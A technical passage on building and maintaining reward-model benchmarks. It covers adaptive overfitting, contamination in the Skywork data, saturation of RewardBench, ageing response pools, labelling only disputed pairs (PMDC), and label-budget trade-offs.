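*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows a cleaner way to develop a judge on public labels. It used 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains to develop the judge's written instructions, and tested the judge on the rest. This prevents the instructions from fitting the test cases, but it left only 60 test prompts in the precise-instructions domain, where a score near 50% has a standard error of 6.5 points.

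The table assumes that the developer fixes the list of candidates in advance. A developer who uses each score to decide what to try next can overfit much faster. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. Suppose someone submits 100 random answer sheets for 1,000 hidden pairs, flips every answer on any sheet that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote across the sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60%, even though no one has read a response. With 500 sheets, it would score about 71%.

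Reusable-holdout methods limit what each submission reveals. In *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the organiser compares a candidate's score on public data with its score on hidden data. If the two roughly agree, the developer learns only the public score. Otherwise, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added, and each such answer uses up part of a limited allowance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a simpler rule, under which the leaderboard shows a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin.

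These methods have proven guarantees that hold however the developer behaves, but the guarantees are useful only for large test sets. Blum and Hardt's bound on the error scales as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n items. With 50 submissions and 1,000 pairs, this is 22 percentage points before any constant factor, which is too large to help a benchmark builder. The methods may still work well in practice, where few developers try to extract the labels.

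Evidence from image recognition suggests that ordinary reuse does less damage than the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues used the original procedure to build a new test set after researchers had competed on the old one for years. Accuracy fell by 11–14%, but models that did better on the old set generally also did better on the new one. If developers had merely fitted the old test set, their gains should have shrunk on the new one. But ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so small reward-model benchmarks have less protection against the effects of reuse.

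A developer can avoid an inflated score by choosing the winning candidate on one part of the labels and scoring it once on another. This works however many candidates the developer tries.

### Contamination

Contamination means benchmark items, or close copies of them, appear in a candidate's training data. If a share c of the items has leaked and the candidate gets all of those right, its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy b by c(1 − b). Leaks are hard to prove from a score alone, as with RAFT-3B's suspiciously high result on Anthropic's test pairs.

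The best-documented case concerns Skywork's first public preference dataset, which contains about 80,000 pairs. *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, a note by RewardBench maintainer Nathan Lambert, reports that some of the top reward models had trained on prompts that overlapped with the benchmark. The overlap came mainly through Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and letting it write the user's request. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts and that the model reproduced them. The overlap could therefore have arisen without anyone at Skywork copying from RewardBench.

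The search was for sequences of seven to thirteen words that appeared in both a training prompt and a RewardBench prompt. Liu and colleagues published the counts for their own data and two other popular datasets.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original version | 673 | 5,402 |
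| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The 673 matches cover 23% of RewardBench. According to Lambert's breakdown, 530 of them are in mathematics and code. Skywork made the cleaned version by removing 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra. This eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts but only a third of the matching RewardBench prompts, so most of the affected test prompts still shared a phrase with the remaining data. Many of these remaining matches are probably harmless, because a common opening, such as a request to write a function that takes a list of numbers, is enough for a match.

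Retraining on the cleaned data did not lower scores, as it should have if the leak had raised them. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1%, and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. Their scores on the reasoning section, where most of the matches were, rose by 0.5 and 2.0 points respectively. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. The standard errors are about half a point, so the overall gains may be due to chance, but if the leak had given a large benefit, scores would have dropped noticeably.

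One likely reason is that the training data shared prompts with RewardBench but not answers. Magpie Ultra has its own responses, ranked by another reward model, so a candidate could train on a test prompt without learning which of RewardBench's two responses was preferred. Results from the other datasets also support this explanation. Preference 700K has the largest overlap, yet Llama 3.1 8B trained on it scored only 86.9%. Liu and colleagues think the preferences in the removed pairs may have conflicted with RewardBench's. They also got 96.8% from a further filtered dataset, and said it was unclear whether the gain came from overfitting or from a better reward signal.

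A word search misses paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with reordered options, so Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, looked for overfitting in a model's behaviour. The test used 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, each with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the responses. The answer appears elsewhere in each response, so the old labels still apply.

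| Skywork reward model | Drop | Accuracy on edited items | Accuracy on original items |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2-40M, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 points | 66.9% | 80.5% |
| V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| V2, built on Qwen3 8B | 5.9 | 63.6% | 69.5% |
| v0.2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 53.9% | 59.7% |
| v0.1, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 53.0% | 58.5% |

Every model lost some accuracy, so the edit probably made the items harder. V2-40M, which was trained on more data than the related model in the second row, lost three times as much accuracy and fell behind it. Wang interprets this as overfitting to the format of the JudgeBench items, and as possible but not definite evidence of contamination. The drops amount to a net 21 verdicts for V2-40M and 7 for the related model. The difference of 14 is at most about two and a half standard errors, so a builder would want to repeat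 the test with other edits before alleging contamination.

Edits like this are an easy remedy because they create new items without new labels. A builder can reword prompts, rename the people in a story or change the layout of both responses. The only extra work is checking that each edit leaves the verdict unchanged.

### Saturation

The best RewardBench score rose from 86% at the launch in March 2024 to over 95% by December, according to Wang's earlier post *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*. Skywork reported 97.8% in July 2025. Scores also rose on RM-Bench, which was designed to resist preferences for style. The best model scored about 70% when RM-Bench was published, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists Skywork's V2-40M model at 96.0%.

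The same improvement raises a candidate's score less when the score is already near the top of the scale. Going from 70% to 80% multiplies a candidate's odds of being right by about 1.7, but the same multiplication takes a candidate from 95% to only 97%. If the candidates' errors are independent, detecting that smaller gap takes about five times as many pairs.

Wrong labels further lower the highest meaningful score. Wang suspects that about 95% of RewardBench's labels are correct, though this is a personal estimate, not an audit result. If so, a reward model that scores 97.8% must agree with the wrong label on at least 56% of the mislabelled pairs. Wang describes two ways this could happen. The good and bad answers to the mathematics problems format the final answer differently, which gives a model a clue unrelated to correctness. GPT-4 also labelled many of the harder chat questions, and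 models trained on its judgments did better on those questions than on the ones humans labelled. Tuning a reward model to gain another point on such a set may make it worse in use.

The remedy depends on whether the labels or the items have stopped being informative, so the builder should first relabel a random sample to estimate the label error rate. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 300 pairs would estimate it to within about 2.5 percentage points. Rechecking only the pairs where the leading candidates' choices differ from the label takes fewer new labels to find errors, but it corrects only the errors that lower those candidates' scores and misses any they share with the oracle.

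If the labels are sound, the builder needs harder items that still test something developers need. Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. Part of this drop comes from asking models to pick one response out of four. A model that prefers the correct response in 90% of pairwise comparisons would rank it above three wrong responses only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Another part comes from the precise-instruction domain, where Wang found that models with an average above 75% commonly scored about 40%. Leaving that domain out would raise their averages by about 7 points. Wang doubts that the domain's constraints, such as avoiding a particular letter, matter much to real users.

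Models still had room to improve on RewardBench 2 in 2026. The best model in Malik and colleagues' table scored 84.1%. *Skill-RM* (2026), a system that lets a language model consult rubrics and run checks before it judges, reached 85.0% in June, and 86.0% when it also received material such as reference answers for individual items, which the benchmark doesn't normally provide. The overall score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so these results are nearly tied. In late summer 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, a catalogue of item-level results, marked the original RewardBench as saturated but not RewardBench 2, for which it listed results from 188 models.

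A response pool can also saturate even when every label is correct. *Skill-RM* tested selection from ten stored answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Perfect selection would have scored 97.9%, and the same language model without Skill-RM already scored 97.7%, so no reward model could improve on it by more than 0.2 points on that pool. A benchmark builder can detect saturation before testing any candidate by comparing the score from perfect selection with that of an ordinary judge.

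### Ageing responses

Four small models from 2024 generated the responses in the automatically checked half of PPE, and Chen and colleagues' pool came from Llama 2. A reward model in use today has to score responses from much stronger models, which make different mistakes.

Suppose obvious errors decide which response is better in 60% of the pairs in an old pool, and subtle errors decide it in the other 40%. For pairs of a current model's responses, the shares are 10% and 90%.

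| Candidate | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Score on the old pool | Accuracy on current responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 65% | 80% | 67.5% |
| Q | 80% | 75% | 78% | 75.5% |

P leads on the stored labels, but Q is much better on what the language model now writes. A builder who knows which kind of error each pair contains can reweight the pairs to match the current mix of errors. In this example, reweighting 1,000 pairs correctly ranks Q above P, but the result is only about as precise as one from 490 pairs. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of error that the old models never made.

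Adding new responses to the pool creates a different problem, because they have no labels. If a candidate selects one, the builder has to label it, guess its rating or leave it out. Suppose candidate P picks a new response on 80% of prompts and candidate Q on 40%, and the new picks deserve an 8 while the old picks deserve a 7. P's true average is 7.8 and Q's is 7.4. If the builder gives unlabelled responses the old pool's mean of 6, P gets 6.2 and Q gets 6.6, so P ranks below Q even though its picks are better on average. Leaving the new responses out for all candidates restores the old benchmark.

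Researchers in information retrieval have studied this problem for decades. They evaluate search systems on fixed collections with too many documents for people to judge them all. At TREC, an annual series of evaluations that began in 1992, organisers take the highest-ranked documents from each participating system, merge them into a pool and have assessors judge only those. Standard scoring counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant, so a later system may score too low if it finds relevant documents that no earlier system had retrieved.

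Zobel examined this risk in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998) by removing the judged documents that only one system had contributed and then scoring that system as if it were new. The pools had missed many relevant documents, but comparisons between systems were still reliable. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin ran a harder test in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), using neural search models on a collection from 1999 and having assessors judge documents that the original pool had missed. Most of these documents were irrelevant. The system rankings before and after the new judgments had a Kendall correlation above 0.99 (1 means the same order).

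In *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* (2007), Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues found that when a collection is large relative to the pool, the judged documents tend to be those that contain the words of the topic's title. A system that finds relevant documents by other means then scores too low. Old judgments therefore stay useful when the original pool was deep and came from varied systems.

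Treating unjudged items as bad by default works poorly for reward models. A random unjudged document is probably irrelevant, but a new response from a stronger language model is probably better than most of the old pool. Zobel's test still applies to reward models and needs no new labels. The builder removes the newest reference policy's responses, rescores all the candidates and checks whether their order changes. A large change suggests that the next generation of language models will also alter the ranking.

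When new responses need labels, the original oracle may be gone and its replacement may be stricter. To estimate the average shift in ratings, the builder should have the new oracle also rate a random sample of the old responses. If the gap between old and new ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, re-rating 200 responses gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.07. Giving the new responses their own prompts is safer still, because no comparison then mixes ratings from two oracles.

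### A maintenance procedure

1. **Hide part of the labelled set from the start.** The builder draws the reserve at random within each type of prompt, so that it matches the public part. With 500 pairs in each part and a true accuracy of 80%, the gap between a candidate's two scores has a standard error of 2.5 points. Subtracting the average gap of many trusted candidates removes differences in difficulty and, at a correlation of 0.5, lowers this to about 1.8 points. The reserve can then detect overfitting of about 5 points, but not of 1 or 2. The builder should run candidates on it in person, because a developer who receives the prompts can label them independently. Candidates that are available only through a company's servers will reveal the prompts to that company, so they should get a separate part of the reserve.

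2. **Limit submissions to the hidden part.** Two per developer per quarter is a reasonable start. The builder can round published scores to whole points and ask how many variants the developer tried on the public part. A candidate that was the best of 1,000 deserves more suspicion than one of three.

3. **Check for overlap before accepting a score.** The builder searches the training data for shared word sequences when the developer discloses it, and runs edited items when the developer doesn't. After the Skywork case, Lambert added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the affected data. Wang points out that such flags give developers a reason to hide their data, and proposes labelling every model as open-source, open-weight or closed instead. That seems the better rule, since it makes secrecy visible too.

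4. **Keep part of the labelling budget for replacement.** Hiding labels doesn't stop candidates from improving, and Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that hidden test data gave no protection against saturation, while expert curation helped. A builder with 25,600 ratings and 32 responses per prompt could label 625 prompts at once and keep 5,600 ratings for another 175. Compared with labelling all 800 immediately, this raises the initial standard error by about 13%. The later prompts should come from recent use and the responses from current language models.

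5. **Retire old prompts by age or at random.** Dropping those that the current leaders get right would lower the leaders' scores more than anyone else's. Spending the replacement budget only where candidates disagree can change their ranking as well, and such labels need separate scoring. Each change gets a version number, and the builder runs the earlier candidates on the new items so that old and new reward models remain comparable. This takes computing time but no labels beyond those already bought for the replacement, as long as the older models are still available to run.

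## Labelling only where candidates disagree

When two reward models prefer the same response in a pair, they are either both right or both wrong. A label on that pair changes both accuracies by the same amount, so it doesn't help show which model is more accurate. A builder collecting new labels only to compare two candidates can therefore skip every pair on which they agree.

Suppose candidates P and Q disagree on a share d of the pairs, and P is right on a share p of the disputed ones. Q is right on the rest, so

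accuracy of P − accuracy of Q = dp − d(1 − p) = d(2p − 1)

Measuring d takes no labels, because both candidates can score an unlabelled pool. Only p requires an oracle.

For example, suppose d is 0.15 and the builder buys 300 labels. If the builder draws 300 disputed pairs at random and P is right on 180 of them, p is 0.6 and P leads by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 4.7. If the builder draws the 300 from all pairs instead, only about 45 will be disputed, and the interval around the same lead will run from −1.4 to 7.4. When the candidates are nearly tied, the standard error with m labels is d/√m for random disputed pairs and √(d/m) for random pairs from the whole pool, which here gives 0.9 and 2.2 points. Reaching 0.9 by drawing from the whole pool would take 2,000 labels, which is 1/d times as many, and about 1,700 of them would go to pairs on which the candidates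 agree.

| Share of pairs disputed | Standard error, 300 disputed pairs | Standard error, 300 random pairs | Random pairs needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 points | 1.3 points | 6,000 |
| 15% | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2,000 |
| 26% | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1,154 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 3.7 | 750 |

The 26% row comes from *JudgeProfile* (2026), in which two model judges gave the same overall verdict on 74.0% of 50,013 response pairs, averaged over all pairings of 21 judges. Strong candidates must disagree less often, since two reward models that are each right on 95% of pairs can differ on at most 10%. Labelling only those disagreements reduces the number of labels at least tenfold. By contrast, the saving from using a model judge's predictions shrinks as candidates improve. At the 60 cents per human label assumed earlier, 300 labels cost $180 and 2,000 cost $1,200, so a builder who labels only disagreements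 may be able to afford human labellers instead of using a model judge.

Disputed pairs alone aren't enough to work out how accurate either candidate is. A lead of 3 points could mean 93% against 90%, or 63% against 60%. If the builder already knows Q's accuracy, they can add the difference to get P's. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) applies this method to two versions of a program that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in recordings from implanted monitors. The versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, so experts had 93% fewer to label.

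The old version had a known specificity of 72.7%, the share of recordings without the condition that it correctly cleared. From this, Musgrove and colleagues estimated 87.5% for the new version, which scored 88.9% on a separate set of 1,372 fully labelled recordings. The two figures were close partly by luck. The old version scored 81.4% on the second set, and adding the same 14.8-point gain to that would have given 96% for the new version. A reward-model builder who takes Q's accuracy from a stored benchmark risks a similar error if the new pool is easier or harder.

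### Scores that depend on agreed pairs

If two candidates, P and Q, choose among four responses, they can pick different ones and both be wrong. The difference in their accuracy is then d(p − q), where d is the share of prompts on which they disagree, and p and q are the shares of those prompts that P and Q get right. The prompts on which they agree still cancel out of this difference, but they don't cancel for every score.

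In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) tested this approach in 108 comparisons among sets of four or eight simple classifiers. On average, at least two classifiers disagreed on 20.9% of the items. Labelling those items settled which classifier was most accurate in all 108 comparisons, but never settled which was best on a measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. That measure also depends on the labels of items where the classifiers agree, because two classifiers can make the same mistake with different confidence.

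*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which labels on the disagreements alone do not determine which classifier has the higher F1. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are positive with the share of positive items that are flagged. Two classifiers disagree on three of ten items. The first flags all three, only one of which is positive, and the second flags none of them. Both flag another three items, and neither flags the remaining four. Suppose four of the ten items are positive in total. If the other three positives are among the items neither flagged, the first classifier scores 0.20 and the second scores 0. If they are the three items both flagged, the first scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.86.

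Some reward-model scores require labels even where the candidates agree. Harm-aware accuracy can count a wrong ranking against one candidate but not another, depending on how each scores the policy's own responses, so the builder needs labels on pairs that both candidates rank the same way. RETA divides by the average rating of the whole pool, so the builder also needs ratings for responses that neither candidate selects.

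### Choosing the most disputed pairs

Labelling a random sample of disputed pairs lets us estimate the difference in accuracy between candidates. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) label only the most extreme disputes instead. Their method, PMDC, adapts a 2008 approach for comparing models of perceived image quality and has five steps.

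1. The team drew 1,000 prompts from a collection built on six tests of language models, including MMLU and GSM8K. It had rewritten the prompts into more complex variants to reduce overlap with training data. Five language models, chosen at random from 20, answered each prompt. This gave 5,000 unlabelled responses, or 10,000 pairs.
2. Ten reward models scored every response. Because their scales differ, the team set each model's lowest score in the pool to 0 and its highest to 1, and placed the rest proportionally between them (min-max scaling).
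3. For every two reward models, A and B, the team calculated a discrepancy for each pair of responses:

   D = |(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|

For two reward models, A and B, D measures how far their preferences differ on a pair of responses. If A prefers response 1 by 0.6 and B prefers response 2 by 0.3, D is 0.9. In each match-up between two reward models, the ten pairs with the largest D went to the oracle, Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the better response in each pair. Ten reward models form 45 match-ups, so this makes 450 labels. A reward model won the point if it agreed with the oracle and its opponent didn't. The team then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the points, with reward models in place of responses, to get a single ranking.

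| Rank | Reward model | Bradley–Terry score | Agreement with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6% |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8% |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 0.753 | 65.3% |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9% |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.000 | 48.3% |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1% |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6% |
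| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | −0.507 | 36.7% |
| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0% |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9% |

The scores imply that the leader would win about 77% of its disputes with the runner-up. The last row is surprising because that model led the original RewardBench 2 results. Luo and colleagues report substantial rank changes between the two tests and conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate this model's robustness.

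PMDC calls for 450 labels, while labelling all 10,000 pairs would have taken 22 times as many. But the published agreement rates don't fit 450 labels. With that many, each reward model would have been tested on 90 pairs, and no whole number of correct verdicts out of 90 gives the published rate of 91.6%. All ten rates do fit 900 pairs per model, or 4,500 labels in total, which is also the number of labelled pairs the team later used for training. The main ranking may therefore be based on ten times as many labels as PMDC calls for.

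Other results suggest that fewer pairs per match-up would have been enough. The team varied the number from 2 to 100, and rankings from five pairs were very close to those from 100. It also repeated the whole procedure five times with new draws of prompts and language models, and most reward models kept the same rank or moved by one place.

### How far to trust the ranking

Labelling every pair is a weak baseline, since a builder would rarely need to do it. If two reward models disagree on a quarter of the pairs, labelling 1,000 randomly chosen pairs is enough to estimate the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 points.

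Luo and colleagues also tried random selection at an equal budget, with ten random pairs for each match-up, and the rankings varied much more from run to run. But at the same rate of disagreement, only two or three of those ten pairs would be disputed. A better comparison would use ten random disputed pairs, to separate the benefit of choosing extreme disputes from the benefit of skipping agreed pairs. Another option is to label 450 random pairs and test all ten reward models on every one. Each match-up would then have about 112 disputed pairs, because each label can be used to score all ten models.

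Stable results can also be wrong. Suppose P and Q disagree on 15% of pairs, and P is right on 30% of the most extreme tenth of these disputes and 60% of the rest. Over all the disputes p is 0.57, so P is more accurate than Q by 2.1 percentage points. But PMDC selects the most extreme disputes, and P would lose 70% of those. For the same reason, the 24.9% in the last row doesn't estimate that reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, and the average has to be close to 50% because almost every selected pair has two reward models that prefer different responses, so only one of them can match the label.

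Very large disagreements between candidates may still deserve attention, because they are a good place to look for the overrated responses that do harm in best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues didn't compare the PMDC ranking with downstream performance, so it is an open question whether it predicts performance in either use better than RewardBench 2 does.

The rescaling can also affect the result. Suppose reward models A and B each have scores spread over 20 points, and consider two pairs of responses.

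| Pair | A's preference | B's preference | D when B's range is 20 | D when B's range is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | response 1 by 8 points | response 2 by 1 point | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Second | response 1 by 5 points | response 2 by 6 points | 0.55 | 0.31 |

PMDC would choose the second pair, on which both models have a clear preference. If B gives one odd response an extreme score that stretches its range to 100 points, PMDC chooses the first pair instead, on which A's scores are far apart and B's are almost equal. A single outlier can make PMDC test B on its weakest preferences and A on its strongest. The meaningless shifts in score from one prompt to another also widen the range. Dividing each model's scores by the typical gap between its scores for two responses to the same prompt would avoid most of the problem.

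An extreme score can also put the same pair of responses into many match-ups. If a reward model strongly prefers one response and the nine models it is compared with don't, that pair may be among the ten most disputed in all nine match-ups. One wrong label from the oracle would then count nine times.

Three researchers judged 200 of the selected pairs to check the oracle. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with their majority vote on 94.5%, GLM-4-Plus on 93.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92.5%. These rates are high for disputed material, and well above what judges achieved on *OSReward*'s hard runs, probably because one reward model had made an obvious mistake on most of the selected pairs. A model judge is therefore a reasonable oracle for this method, but the figures don't apply to ordinary disputes, where the candidates are often closer in quality.

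Some verdicts still depend on taste. In one published case, the prompt is a question about what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that the others won't follow and that a 1958 Disney film spread the myth. The oracle preferred the more comprehensive response, while a Skywork reward model preferred the shorter one. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's bias towards short answers, but the disagreement could equally come from the oracle's preference for detail.

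The team also trained a reward model on the 4,500 labelled pairs and reports that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. However, the six domain scores reported for the trained model average 58.0%, so the gain appears to be 1.2 points, or about one standard error. The labels may well be useful for training, but this result is weak evidence that they are.

### Adding another candidate

PMDC compares each new reward model with all the existing ones. At ten pairs per match-up, adding an eleventh model takes 100 new labels, and adding a twelfth takes another 110.

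Testing a newcomer on the disputes that the oracle has already judged saves labels, but it penalises the candidates whose disagreements determined which pairs were labelled. Suppose P and Q are each right on 90% of all pairs, and the newcomer, R, is right on 80%, with errors unrelated to theirs. On the pairs where P and Q disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy is 50%, while R still gets 80%. R therefore looks 30 points better than the average of P and Q, although each of them is 10 points more accurate than R across all pairs. The same bias arises when a builder adds labels from disputes to a stored benchmark without correcting for how those pairs were chosen.

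Labelling every pair on which any two candidates disagree is enough to compare the current candidates, but the saving shrinks quickly as candidates are added. If ten candidates are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are unrelated, all ten agree on only 11% of pairs. Real reward models share many of their errors, so they would agree more often, but skipping agreed pairs still works best for a final choice between two or three candidates.

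### Keeping a record of the sampling probabilities

A builder can concentrate on informative disputes and still estimate ordinary accuracy by giving each pair a known chance of being labelled. If the pool has M pairs, and pair i has a probability πᵢ of getting a label, then

accuracy of P − accuracy of Q = (1/M) × sum of xᵢ/πᵢ over the labelled disputes

on average, where xᵢ is 1 if P is right and −1 if Q is right. The division by πᵢ works as it did for the human labels that corrected a model judge.

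In the earlier example, the pool of 10,000 pairs contains 150 extreme disputes and 1,350 ordinary ones. The builder labels 60 of the extreme disputes (π = 0.4) and 240 of the ordinary ones (π = 0.178). P is right on 18 of the 60 and on 144 of the 240. The extreme disputes contribute (18 − 42)/0.4 = −60, and the ordinary ones contribute (144 − 96)/0.178 = 270. The sum is 210, so P leads by 210/10,000, or 2.1 points, which is the correct answer. Without the weights, P's 162 correct verdicts out of 300 would give a lead of 1.2 points.

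If the labels will only be used to compare P and Q, the builder can skip the pairs where they agree. If the labels will also be used to evaluate later candidates, every pair needs some chance of selection, because a later candidate R may disagree with P on a pair where P and Q agree. Suppose the builder labels 300 of the 1,500 disputed pairs at random and 2% of the 8,500 agreed pairs, or 470 pairs in all. If R differs from P on a tenth of the agreed pairs and half of the disputed ones, the comparison between R and P has a standard error of about 2.1 points when they are nearly tied. Drawing all 470 pairs at random from the pool would give a standard error of 1.8 points. This design is therefore slightly less precise than random sampling for comparing R with P, although it is much more precise for comparing P with Q.

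The probabilities can also change as verdicts come in, provided that the builder records each probability before the draw. Statisticians were choosing which items to label when comparing models well before reward models existed. In 2012, Sawade and colleagues published a method for comparing two predictive models within a fixed labelling budget. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) describes this method and extends it to every pair in a larger group of models.

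Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive the most precise way to spend a budget on people's preferences between language models. Between a minimum and 1, the probability of buying a label is proportional to

√(influence on the ranking × variability of the verdict/cost of the label)

Influence here means the squared effect of that preference on the models' scores. The variance is 0.25 for a comparison on which people split evenly and 0.09 for one on which they split 90 to 10. At equal cost and influence, the rule makes the evenly split comparison 1.7 times as likely to be labelled. A comparison that costs four times as much to label is half as likely to be labelled, other things being equal. The rule would therefore direct human labels away from many of PMDC's extreme disputes, where people's verdicts appear easy to predict, and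 towards comparisons on which people split more evenly.

The measured gain was small. In 50 simulated runs with an equal budget, the rule reduced the mean squared error of three kinds of ranking score by 4% to 15% compared with random collection, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped for all three. Frauen and colleagues also warn that estimates become unstable when some comparisons are very unlikely to be labelled, because a label collected with probability 0.01 counts as much as 100 labels that were certain to be collected.

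Prediction-powered inference, which uses cheap judge labels to make estimates from human labels more precise, can be combined with adaptive collection. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) ranked ten language models from 10,000 votes per trial. In one experiment, 90% of the votes went to comparisons involving a model that could still be the best, and the rest went to random comparisons. This targeting raised the share of trials that correctly identified the best model, with statistical confidence, from 38% to 52%, and adding the judge's predictions raised it to 74%.

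Another experiment showed that the weights were essential. Its collection rule usually compared two of the five models that were leading at the time. Intervals meant to contain the true difference 90% of the time did so in as few as 40% of trials when the analysis ignored the sampling probabilities, but in at least 88% when it used the weights. Sargent and colleagues also prove that an imperfect judge can't fully replace random sampling. If the chance of choosing some comparison falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, in which four times as many votes halve the error.

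Both teams tested their methods on language models, not on reward models. Sargent and colleagues used a reward model in their ranking experiments, but only to simulate human voters. The gains reported for chatbots may not carry over to reward models, because the labels are used differently. A vote between two chatbots' replies concerns only those two chatbots, so a platform gains a lot by choosing the right pairs to compare. With reward models, one human label can be used to test every candidate, so the platform has to choose which responses to label instead.

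Sargent and colleagues' intervals also assume that the builder decides before collection begins when to stop. A builder who checks the result after every label and stops at the first significant lead will find false differences more often than the stated rate. For a comparison of two candidates, the simplest safeguard is to decide in advance how many disputed pairs to label. Alternatively, the builder can keep labelling until the remaining disputes can no longer change the winner, as Kuboyama does for classifiers. This leaves no statistical doubt about the winner on the pool, but proving a lead among 1,500 disputes takes at least 751 labels, even if one candidate wins every one.

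## When stored labels cost less than fresh ones

A stored pool of k prompts with N responses each costs kN labels, however many candidates the builder later tests. With fresh labels, the builder pays only for the responses that each candidate selects. If every candidate selects s responses per prompt, M candidates cost M × k × s labels, and the two totals are equal when

M = kN/(ks) = N/s

The number of prompts cancels out, so the break-even point depends only on the share of the pool that a candidate selects. For 100 prompts with 256 responses each, a pool of 25,600 labels, the figures are:

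| Score | Fresh labels per candidate | Candidates at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | 100 | 256 |
| Top sixteenth | 1,600 | 16 |
| Top quarter | 6,400 | 4 |
| Top half | 12,800 | 2 |

This assumes that all labels cost the same and that no two candidates select the same response. It also leaves out RETA's normaliser, the average rating of all the responses to a prompt. A builder using fresh labels would have to estimate that average from a random sample. Sampling sixteen responses per prompt would require 1,600 labels and give the estimate a standard error of about 4%. All the candidates can share these labels if they score the same responses.

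### What the larger purchase includes

A stored pool of 256 labelled responses per prompt costs more up front than 100 fresh labels, but it gives the best-of-n result for every n up to 256 at no extra cost, and the results for smaller n are much more precise. The 100 fresh labels, with one rating per prompt, give the result for only one value of n. If a reward model does badly at n = 256, they can't show whether it would have done well at n = 16.

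At n = 16, the pool carries about as much information as 31 independently selected responses per prompt. Under the variances assumed earlier (a between-prompt standard deviation of 0.5 points, single ratings with a standard deviation of 2, and two candidates that share half their picks), the standard error of a comparison is

√((0.25 + 4/31)/100) = 0.062

With one fresh pick per prompt, the variance for each prompt is 0.25 + 4, so matching the stored pool's precision takes about 1,120 prompts. If the builder pays separately for each candidate's picks, the stored pool breaks even at 23 candidates, not 256. A pool of 800 prompts with 32 responses each costs the same and is more precise at n = 16, which lowers the break-even point to 12.

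### Labelling on demand

A builder can generate the whole pool, label a response only when a candidate first selects it, and reuse that label for later candidates. Every response a candidate selects then has a label, so the candidate's top-quarter average is exactly what it would be if the whole pool were labelled.

If each candidate selects a quarter of the responses independently of the others, a response escapes all M candidates with probability 0.75^M. The labelled share is therefore

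1 − 0.75^M

Real candidates overlap more than this. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) reports that different systems generally retrieved many of the same documents in TREC-COVID, an evaluation of search engines. The last two columns of the table assume that any two candidates share half their selections, and that their scores are normally distributed with one common factor.

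| Candidates | Share labelled, independent | Labels | Share labelled, half shared | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6,400 | 25% | 6,400 |
| 2 | 44% | 11,200 | 38% | 9,600 |
| 4 | 68% | 17,500 | 51% | 13,100 |
| 10 | 94% | 24,200 | 67% | 17,200 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 25,500 | 77% | 19,700 |

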